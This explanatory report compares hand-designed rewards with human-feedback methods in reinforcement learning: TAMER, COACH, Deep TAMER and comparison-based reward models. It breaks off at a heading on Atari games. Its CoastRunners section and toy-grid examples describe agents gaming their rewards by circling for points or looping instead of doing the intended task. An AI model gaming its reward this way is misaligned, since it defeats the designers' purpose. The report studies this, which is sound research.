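# Whether human feedback can replace hand-designed reward functions in reinforcement learning at scale

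## What a reward function is and what replacing it would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives as it acts. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and StarCraft II, to control robots and to refine language models. A rule called the reward function computes the number. Usually a programmer writes this rule and tunes it by hand, and the result is called an engineered reward. Since the 2000s, some researchers have tried to replace that code with people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. They disagree about whether this can work at scale, on long and complicated tasks and with a tolerable amount of human labour.

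### A small example

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy world, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the aim is to be hungry for as few of them as possible.

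The state is the agent's situation at a given step: which square it occupies, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. An action is one of the six things it can do (four moves, eating, drinking). The policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function gives it a number at each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over the episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

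G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

The grid, the walls and the rules about thirst stay the same whatever the agent's goal is. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the environment from the task. Changing only the reward function gives the agent a different task in the same environment.

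For the hungry agent, the obvious reward is 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, because an untrained agent receives only zeros until, by luck, it finds the water, drinks, reaches the food before thirst returns and eats. A dense reward gives useful feedback at almost every step. The best one earlier researchers found, for a version of this world without the time limit, gives −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being thirsty only and 0.5 for being neither. The small gap between −0.05 and −0.01 rewards drinking as a step towards eating. Adding reward for progress in this way is called reward shaping. It usually speeds up learning, but it can also change which policy is best.

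### Writing a reward by hand

The standard reinforcement learning textbook advises designers to specify in the reward what the agent should achieve, not how. Booth and colleagues point out that the same book breaks this rule by adding an exploration bonus, and that practitioners routinely break it too. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error.

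They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour each to design a reward for the food-and-water grid. Participants tried about four reward functions on average. Nearly all of them (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the intended behaviour, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

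One participant, for example, ranked the four situations by how good they seemed and gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1.0 for both. The ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and under these numbers its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. If it walks to the food, it may become thirsty on the way and then get −1.0 for each step until it returns to the water. In the hardest four-by-four layout the walk takes nine steps, so the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving without being thirsty and so being able to eat. Most participants (83%) judged each situation separately in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

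A team that changes its learning settings may also have to redo its hand-written reward. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a nearly unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order. The study's participants were mostly students working for an hour in one toy world. An engineering team with months to spend would presumably make fewer errors, but it would have to choose far more than the four numbers the participants chose.

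The person designing a reward function is often not the person who knows what good behaviour looks like. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between reward functions on behalf of someone else, such as a domain expert, with and without a score of how well each function fitted that person's preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applied the same score to a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners tuned a reward's weights from scratch. Human judgement therefore already enters the engineered reward, but it enters once, through a programmer who has to turn it into arithmetic.

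OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints an example of that arithmetic. The robot is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged figure that moves in two dimensions and has a torso, thigh, leg and foot. Its standard reward, as the documentation in Farama Foundation's *Hopper* sets it out, is dense: a fixed amount for every step it stays upright, plus an amount for forward speed, minus a small cost for large torques. OpenAI's researchers wanted it to do backflips instead, and spent two hours writing this:

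reward = backroll × (1.0 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Backroll is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, and height is the height of the torso. Vel_act is the sum, over the three joints, of each joint's torque times its turning speed, so it is large when the motors push hard in the direction the joints are already moving. Backslide is the speed of backward travel.

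Because backroll multiplies everything else, the agent earns nothing for a high jump without rotation and usually loses reward for rotating forwards. The height term makes rotation worth more in the air. When the last two terms are zero, the reward is 1.375 times the speed of backward rotation at the starting height of 1.25 metres, and 1.6 times that speed at 2 metres. The last two terms favour a hard push-off and a backward drift. The formula includes no term for landing or for completing a flip. It relies on a guess that an agent rewarded for turning backwards while high up will end up flipping, and the only way to test the guess and the weights is to train an agent.

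The hand-designed formula did get the robot to flip, though OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than a backflip learned from people's comparisons. The researchers based that judgment on watching their own videos. Because the formula worked, the backflip is evidence about how much effort each method takes and how polished the result looks, but it does not show that hand design was impossible.

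### A reward that missed its purpose

A reward that is already available can be the wrong one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the goal.

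The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling did bring a higher return than racing. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want is called reward hacking.

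DeepMind (2020) later attributed the circling to faulty reward shaping, in which the targets added a reward that changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, the targets seem more like a substitute for a correct reward than an addition to one. Better shaping helps only if somebody has already written down the real goal, and here nobody had. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the circling, but did not report testing this.

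### The forms of human feedback

People can convey what they want in several ways.

- Live feedback is approval or disapproval that a person gives, with a key or a spoken word, while watching the agent act.
- A comparison is a judgement of which of two pieces of behaviour is better, usually two clips a second or two long.
- A rating is a score for one piece of behaviour by itself.
- A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task.
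- A correction is an improved version of something the agent did, as when a person pushes a robot's arm into the right position.

In both demonstrations and corrections, a person produces behaviour. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes them by scope, since a demonstration usually covers a whole episode and a correction a few steps. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds that researchers generally assume a demonstration to be the best possible behaviour, whereas a correction only has to improve on the behaviour it corrects.

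Demonstrations are limited to tasks that people can do well. It is hard to demonstrate how a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape should move, but many people can see whether it moved properly. The dispute about replacing engineered rewards is therefore mainly about feedback in which people judge behavior, such as comparisons and ratings. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) find that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, but that each answer provides little information.

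### Three meanings of "replace"

In its mildest sense, replacing the engineered reward means that people's judgements define the goal, though the programmer may still add coded terms that help the agent reach it or cover things people cannot judge. For example, the standard simulated-robot tasks penalise large torques, which a person watching a video cannot see. Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed the penalty for that reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A robot builder worried about motor wear would want to restore it, and people would still be defining the goal.

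In a stronger sense, replacing the reward function means that every number the agent learns from comes from human judgement, either directly or through a model fitted to it, so the torque penalty has to be removed. Kaufmann and colleagues set a similar condition for the work they survey, requiring that human feedback be the only source of truth about the objective. This excludes human hints that merely supplement a coded objective.

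In the strictest sense, replacing a hand-designed reward function means leaving no hand-written task knowledge anywhere in the system. That covers the reward, what the agent observes, what counts as one action, where episodes start, and when they end.

A system can replace the reward function in the mildest sense without doing so in the strictest. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, let people train a Tetris-playing agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent ignored the game's score, so its trainers alone decided what it would learn. The researchers did ask the trainers to aim for cleared lines so they could measure performance. But the designers had already chosen the features the agent used to describe the board, so it didn't have to learn them from the screen. They had also defined an action as the final placement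 of a piece, so the agent didn't have to learn to steer, and had built in the effect of each placement, including the removal of full rows. The trainers' feedback only had to adjust the weights on the chosen features.

The rule that ends an episode can also contain knowledge about the task. By default, a Hopper episode ends when the torso's height or angle leaves a set range, which usually means that the robot has fallen. An agent that never sees the reward can still learn from this that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues noticed this and removed such endings from their tests, so that the agent had to learn about falling in some other way. The same rule would also interfere with a backflip, because the torso has to turn through a full circle.

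Hardly any working system could pass the strictest test, because someone always decides what the agent can see and do. The test is more useful as a reminder to check where else a system relies on the designer's knowledge once the reward function no longer contains it. The claim worth testing is that people can supply the whole training signal. Some experiments use synthetic labels, in which a program uses the engineered reward to answer the comparisons in place of people. These experiments can show that comparisons carry enough information to train an agent, but not that people would give the same answers.

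### Where the main views part

Supporters of live training hold that a person should teach the agent as it acts. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer judges an action with its later effects in mind. The agent then only has to choose the action it predicts the trainer will approve of, without working out which of many past actions led to a delayed reward.

Christiano and colleagues argue that using human feedback directly as the reward would take too much of people's time, since agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead ask people to judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, less than 1% of its interactions in their experiments, and train a reward model to predict human judgements. The model then supplies the reward for the rest of the agent's behaviour. In this report, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training of this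 kind.

Other researchers would keep rewards that come from code or instruments, such as a game's score, a passed software test or a physical measurement. They think that rewarding an action based on people's opinion of it beforehand limits the agent to what people already recognise as good, and that basing the reward on the action's consequences avoids this limit.

Human feedback can also be combined with coded reward. Knox and Stone proposed relying on human signals early in learning and on coded reward, where it exists, for fine-tuning. They pursued this idea in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

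The disagreement is partly about whether agents trained on human judgements perform as well as agents trained on engineered rewards, and how many hours of human work that takes. It is also about reward hacking. A learned reward might have kept the boat from going in circles, or it might contain errors of its own for an agent to exploit. OpenAI raised that danger in the same post for rewards that neural networks extrapolate from other games. People also disagree about complex environments, where a task may run for hours and a clip of a second or two may not show whether the agent is doing well.

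## The case for live training by a person

An agent that learns from an engineered reward has to work out which of its past actions earned that reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. If a game gives points only at the end, the decisive action may lie hundreds of steps back. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that a person who watches the agent can remove most of this problem. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly can disapprove at once, knowing that the hole it leaves will cause trouble later. The signal then labels the action itself as good or bad and already accounts for its later effects.

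This turns the problem into supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples. Each example is a situation and an action, labelled with the trainer's signal.

Live training also changes what the agent should maximise. Suppose a trainer gives 2 for every step towards a door and −1 for every step away from it. An agent that adds up its rewards can step back and forth forever, gaining 1 from each round trip. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier researchers often ran into such loops when their agents summed people's feedback as if it were a reward. An agent that considers only the approval for its next action always prefers the step towards the door.

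### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone named their method TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. In the simplest version the model multiplies each feature of the state and action by a weight and adds up the results:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

At every time step the agent runs through the same loop.

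1. It adds up the signals the trainer has given since the previous step. Call the total h.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error, h − Ĥ, for the action the trainer has just judged. It then changes each weight by α × error × feature, where α is a small step size.
3. If h is zero, it leaves the model alone, since the trainer may be distracted, satisfied or gone.
4. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

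In practice, a trainer can keep an agent that always takes the best-looking action from getting stuck in its first habit, because each disapproval lowers the agent's prediction for that action until another action's prediction is higher. This stops working when the trainer doesn't know about the best action and so doesn't disapprove of the second-best.

TAMER's code is close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. On a web page accompanying their 2009 experiments, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from a coded reward, into TAMER. The main changes are to set the discount factor to 0, replace the reward with the human signal, skip the update when the trainer gives no feedback, and always choose the action with the highest predicted signal.

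In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece a second, so each signal clearly belonged to one placement. In faster tasks, several actions go by before the trainer can press a key. Knox and Stone handle this by treating the trainer's delay as random, with a probability density f. Each recent step gets a credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. For a step that began b seconds before the signal and ended e seconds before it,

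credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b.

In one of their tasks, a step lasted about 150 milliseconds, and they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The probability density is therefore 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second, within that range and zero outside it. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the credits are as follows.

| Step, counting back from the signal | Seconds before the signal | Seconds inside the window | Credit |
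|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit because people cannot react that fast. The agent then compares the person's feedback, h, with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions. If it predicted 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 for steps 2, 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 0.15, and an approval of 1 leaves an error of 0.85. The update spreads this error over the three steps in proportion to their credits.

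### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. They could press the approval or disapproval key several times if they felt strongly. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's own objective.

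| Method | By game 3 | Peak, lines per game | Games needed for the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 lines | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 lines | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | no learning until game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | no learning until game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | no learning until game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last three methods start slowly partly by design, since they run a policy for many games before changing it. Even so, no other method in the table came near 66 lines within three games. At its peak, though, the genetic algorithm cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the agents people trained.

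Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning rule was limiting the agent. Some of the stronger programs used the same kind of linear formula over features of the board, so the formula can express far better play, but small updates with a fixed step size may never find the right weights. The experiment does not show whether progress stopped because the learner was weak or because the trainers had no more useful feedback to give.

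Mountain Car is a simpler task with faster decisions. A car sits in a valley between two steep hills and is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. The coded reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the top. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 episodes at a time. The baselines were two versions of Sarsa with the same kind of model, one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20.

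On average, the human-trained agents beat the 3-episode version of Sarsa throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which that version caught up. Over the whole run they lost less time than either version. Much depended on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

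The episode count leaves out work on both sides. Knox and Stone tuned Sarsa through 50 or more rounds of trial runs, which its 20 episodes don't include. According to their published instructions for trainers with a background in AI, those trainers first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up. Part of the agent's speed therefore came from what the trainers had already learned.

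### Bowling from the screen

Designers had chosen the features these agents used to perceive their tasks. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) removed much of that help and had people train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. The player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once as it rolls. The highest possible score is 270.

Two successive screens contain 51,200 pixel values, too many for a linear model to use well, so Warnell and colleagues used a neural network with two parts instead. The first part, an encoder, compresses the two screens into 100 numbers. They trained it beforehand, without human feedback, on screens from an agent acting at random, by making another network reconstruct the screens from the 100 numbers. Only the small part after the encoder learned from the trainer. The program also stored every feedback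 signal with the steps it might refer to, and trained on the stored signals again every ten steps. The trainer gave a new signal only about once every 25 steps, so this reuse let the network learn much more from each one.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes and gave roughly 1,000 signals. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. The average agent passed the trainers' average score after seven minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. When another nine people used the original TAMER on the same screens, their agents learned nothing useful. Double DQN and A3C, which learned from the game's score, also failed in 15 minutes and had still not learned to play well in published runs of 50 to 100 million steps.

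These results are striking for 15 minutes of work, but they come from a single game. Warnell and colleagues tested no others because it is hard to arrange many human training sessions. The trainers' own scores are based on playing the game twice each, just before the training.

The timing of the feedback also weakens the argument for live training. Knox and Stone's trainer disapproves of a bad action because of what it will lead to, but the bowling trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so they responded 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant throw or spin. They were judging outcomes, which brought back part of the credit assignment problem. Warnell and colleagues had to widen the window for credit to cover actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds before the feedback, or about 76 steps at 20 steps a second. A narrower distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested gave worse results.

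Double DQN and A3C turned out to have failed because of the algorithms of the time. In *Agent57* (2020), an agent trained on the score, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, averaged 251 points in Bowling, against 161 for an average human player. But it learned slowly. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) found in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that Agent57 had only 34 points after a billion frames, while random play gets 23. Their improved agent reached 262 after 200 million frames. At Atari's 60 frames a second, that is still about 926 hours of play, some 3,700 times as long as a Deep TAMER session. Training on the game's score can thus take an agent almost to the maximum, but training by a person can get it past human level with far less play.

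### Feedback that depends on what the agent already does

TAMER models the trainer's signal as a function of the situation and the action. If people judged that way, the same action in the same situation would get the same response whatever the agent had done before.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a longer route around them than it needed to, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats).

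The researchers scripted the dog's behavior. For two episodes each dog behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the alright route. On the first step of that episode, feedback averaged 9.8 from people who had been training a bad dog, −18.3 from those with an alright dog, and −10.8 from those with a good dog. People mildly praised or scolded the same step depending on what the dog had done earlier.

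Knox and Stone had half expected this. They wrote in 2008 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and they chose learning methods that give more weight to recent signals. They treated the change as drift for the model to follow. MacGlashan and colleagues think it carries information, because it shows how an action compares with what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the advantage:

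A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s onward. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage (Q − V) of about 1, so it deserves praise. Once the agent has switched to the best action, V is about 3 and the middle action's advantage is about −1. The best action's advantage has shrunk to about zero, which matches how trainers stop praising what an agent reliably gets right.

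However, the dog experiment matches this only loosely. For people whose dog was already doing alright, the alright step was no change, so its advantage was zero, yet their average feedback for it was the lowest of the three groups. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, has no model of the trainer. It applies each signal f directly to the policy π, whose adjustable numbers are θ:

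θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. Approval moves θ in that direction, and disapproval moves it in the opposite direction. The algorithm also applies the signal to earlier actions, with less strength the earlier they are, because people take time to react and may be praising a whole sequence. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classifies TAMER as a replacement for the reward and COACH as guidance for the policy's updates. With either method, a person can still supply the whole training signal.

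One of the researchers used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to a cylinder and then rewarded the whole sequence, but TAMER applied feedback only to actions less than a second old. In the other, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, but after training with the cylinder it had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball.

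MacGlashan and colleagues then built a case that shows how the forgetting happens. Under TAMER, they trained the robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid approvals that added up to a large signal, and to move forward near a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it with a single approval, it drove forward. If the model had learned to predict a signal of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, for example, a signal of 1 would lower the prediction for staying until it fell below the one for moving. TAMER ignores zeros, so it can handle a trainer who stops giving feedback, but not one whose praise gets weaker. Under COACH, any approval makes the action more likely.

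Policy-dependent feedback doesn't necessarily mislead TAMER. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out that the best action still has the highest advantage, so an agent whose model kept up with the changing feedback would choose well. Mixing old labels with new ones can cause errors. TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in their simulated grid, though they mention other experiments in which it did well.

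The same researchers found that COACH ignores the discount factor, so it can settle on a poor policy if the trainer rewards only the immediate result of a step or marks each action right or wrong. They proved that a corrected version converges in both cases and under advantage feedback. TAMER fails when the trainer rewards only immediate results, because it relies on the trainer to think ahead. Psychological evidence suggests that people seldom reward only immediate results. Still, the agent cannot tell from a key press which kind of feedback the trainer means, so each algorithm has to make an assumption about it.

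*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and tested it in the block-building game Minecraft. The encoder was again trained in advance. The agent learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise, in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 feedback signals. The patrol is awkward to express as a simple reward. If the agent gains points at each corner and loses some for crossing the middle, its best policy is to stand in one corner and keep collecting points. A designer could fix this by making the reward depend on which corner comes next, but the trainers only had to give negative feedback when the agent stopped.

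Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block. It often stopped on the patrol, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Two of the paper's authors did all the training and knew how the algorithms worked, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary users would manage.

Larger-scale evidence indicates that live ratings are inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed ratings from 50 people who had each guided agents for 5 to 10 minutes in Bowling and in two games of searching and hiding. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations. For example, a trainer may praise an agent for exploring and later penalise it for not heading to the goal. Their plots show the inconsistency but not its cause, which could also be fatigue or inattention. The pattern was weaker in Bowling, where episodes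 are short and the scene hardly changes, so Bowling may have been a favourable choice for Deep TAMER's one test.

### The trainer's time

Under COACH, the agent learns only while somebody is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues objected that this appears infeasible in domains like Atari, where an agent may need thousands of hours of play to become good. Kapturowski and colleagues' 926 hours for Bowling would take a trainer about 23 weeks at 40 hours a week. At the rate of feedback in the Deep TAMER sessions, the trainer would give about 3.7 million signals in that time.

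This objection applies less to TAMER. Its model predicts the feedback the trainer would have given, so the agent can continue alone, and Christiano and colleagues say only that TAMER's tasks were much simpler. But an agent that acts on a fixed model does not improve. After the fifth game of Tetris, most trainers had stopped and most agents' policies no longer changed. Ji and Chen, who work on live training themselves, call continuous supervision "ultimately unsustainable" and use recorded ratings to train a reward model that takes over when the person leaves.

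Warnell and colleagues would answer that the thousands of hours are needed because the agent learns without a teacher. Their own agents needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop, while Christiano and colleagues' method needed around 10 million steps in a simulator. This answer is convincing for Bowling, because anyone can recognise a good throw and games are short.

The case for live training is weaker in Tetris. Each piece fills four cells and each line has ten, so a game of 586,103 lines takes about 1.5 million pieces. At one piece a second, it would last more than 400 hours. No trainer could sit through such a game, and any 15 minutes of it would presumably contain almost nothing to correct.

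## The case for a reward model learned from comparisons

A person who trains an agent live has to keep up with it. Christiano and colleagues wanted the agent to practise for as long as it needed while people looked at only a small sample of what it did. They argue that for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, a coded reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple one would often lead to reward hacking. People may also be unable to demonstrate the task with the robot's body, but they can usually tell which of two clips shows a better result.

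A reward model can extend a small sample of human judgments to all of an agent's training. For each Atari game, people answered about 5,500 comparisons in roughly five hours, and the agent trained for 50 million steps, with the model supplying a reward at every step. That is about 926 hours of play, which would take a live trainer 23 weeks. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post about the same work, puts the share at around 0.1%, which looks too low for Atari.

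TAMER also fits a model to a person's signals, but its agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Christiano and colleagues' agent treats its model's predictions as rewards and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It has to solve the credit assignment problem itself, but it can find ways to reach approved results that no labeller would have thought of.

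Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from comparisons, but on small problems where a weighted sum of hand-coded features could serve as the reward. Some asked people to compare whole episodes. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which let them gather about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run at the same time, and none waits for the others.

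1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the answers collected so far.

Labelling is heaviest at the start. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an agent acting at random. After that, the labelling rate was proportional to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it fell to half after 2 million frames and to a fifth after 8 million. Some labels have to come late because an improving agent reaches situations missing from the early clips. In Atari, the program trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels to give new ones enough weight.

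The reward models were small neural networks. Their input in Atari games was the last four screens, with the score blacked out so that the network couldn't use it as the reward.

Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward for every step would not change the predictions of which clip a person prefers, because both clips in a pair have the same length. Doubling every reward would not change the best policy. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread. The shift could matter in tasks where the agent can end an episode early, since a positive average reward gives it a reason to keep going, but they had removed such endings.

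They also trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, and averaged the three normalised predictions to get the agent's reward. They used the same models to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, a pair ranks high if the models' predicted chances that the left clip wins are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks low if all three are 0.5, even though each prediction is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question.

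### From choices to numbers

The reward model has to produce a number for every step, but people give only one answer per pair of clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of predicted rewards over the two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

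Only the difference between the sums matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training makes the model's predictions fit the answers by reducing a loss, which for one pair is

loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are ½. The program discards pairs the person marked "can't tell".

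Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(1) is about 2.7, and P is 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes answer carelessly even when the choice is obvious. This lowers P to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.84.

| Person's answer | Loss with P = 0.88 | Loss with P = 0.84 |
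|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Clip 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Tie | 1.13 | 1.01 |

If the person chooses clip 1, as the model predicted, training changes the model little. If the person chooses clip 2, the loss is large, and training lowers the rewards in clip 1 and raises those in clip 2. If the person calls a tie, training brings the two clips' total rewards closer, because the loss for a tie is lowest (0.69) when the totals are equal.

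The random-answer assumption limits the damage from mistaken answers by keeping the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on any answer is at most 3.0. Without it, one mistaken answer on a pair whose sums differ by 10 would produce a loss of 10, and training might distort many good predictions to reduce that one loss.

A person's choice between two clips doesn't show which of the 25 steps made one clip better. The model has to learn that from many comparisons. If people consistently prefer clips in which an enemy ship explodes, whatever else the clips contain, the best fit assigns reward to the explosion or to events that usually happen just before it. The learned reward can therefore be denser than the score it replaces.

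Because people judge whole clips, they can also correct some of the loops that agents trained on summed live feedback get stuck in. If people prefer a clip of the agent standing at a door to one of it pacing back and forth, training pushes the reward model to give the pacing a lower total reward. This works only if people see the loop and it is short enough to show up in a clip.

### Eight simulated robots

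Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had an engineered reward. They hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure the result. The eight robotics tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot, the Ant, walk.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents trained on the learned reward nearly matched, on average, agents trained on the engineered reward, though their training was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the engineered reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the scale of the rewards or the bonus they gave for varied actions could also explain the gap.

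Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was the Ant task, where human labels worked significantly better. Labellers were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping. The engineered reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The researchers gave the labellers quite specific instructions. For the Hopper, labellers were to judge first by how far a particular joint moved to the right, and to use its height to break ties. For the Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a dot, they were to prefer an arm that stayed at a medium distance over one that was near for a while and then far. The researchers knew the engineered rewards and had in effect restated the tasks in English. The robotics results are good evidence that people with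 no knowledge of the algorithm can apply a stated criterion well enough to train an agent, but weaker evidence about people who have only a vague idea of what they want. The Ant's advantage also came partly from a researcher's choice of wording.

### Seven Atari games

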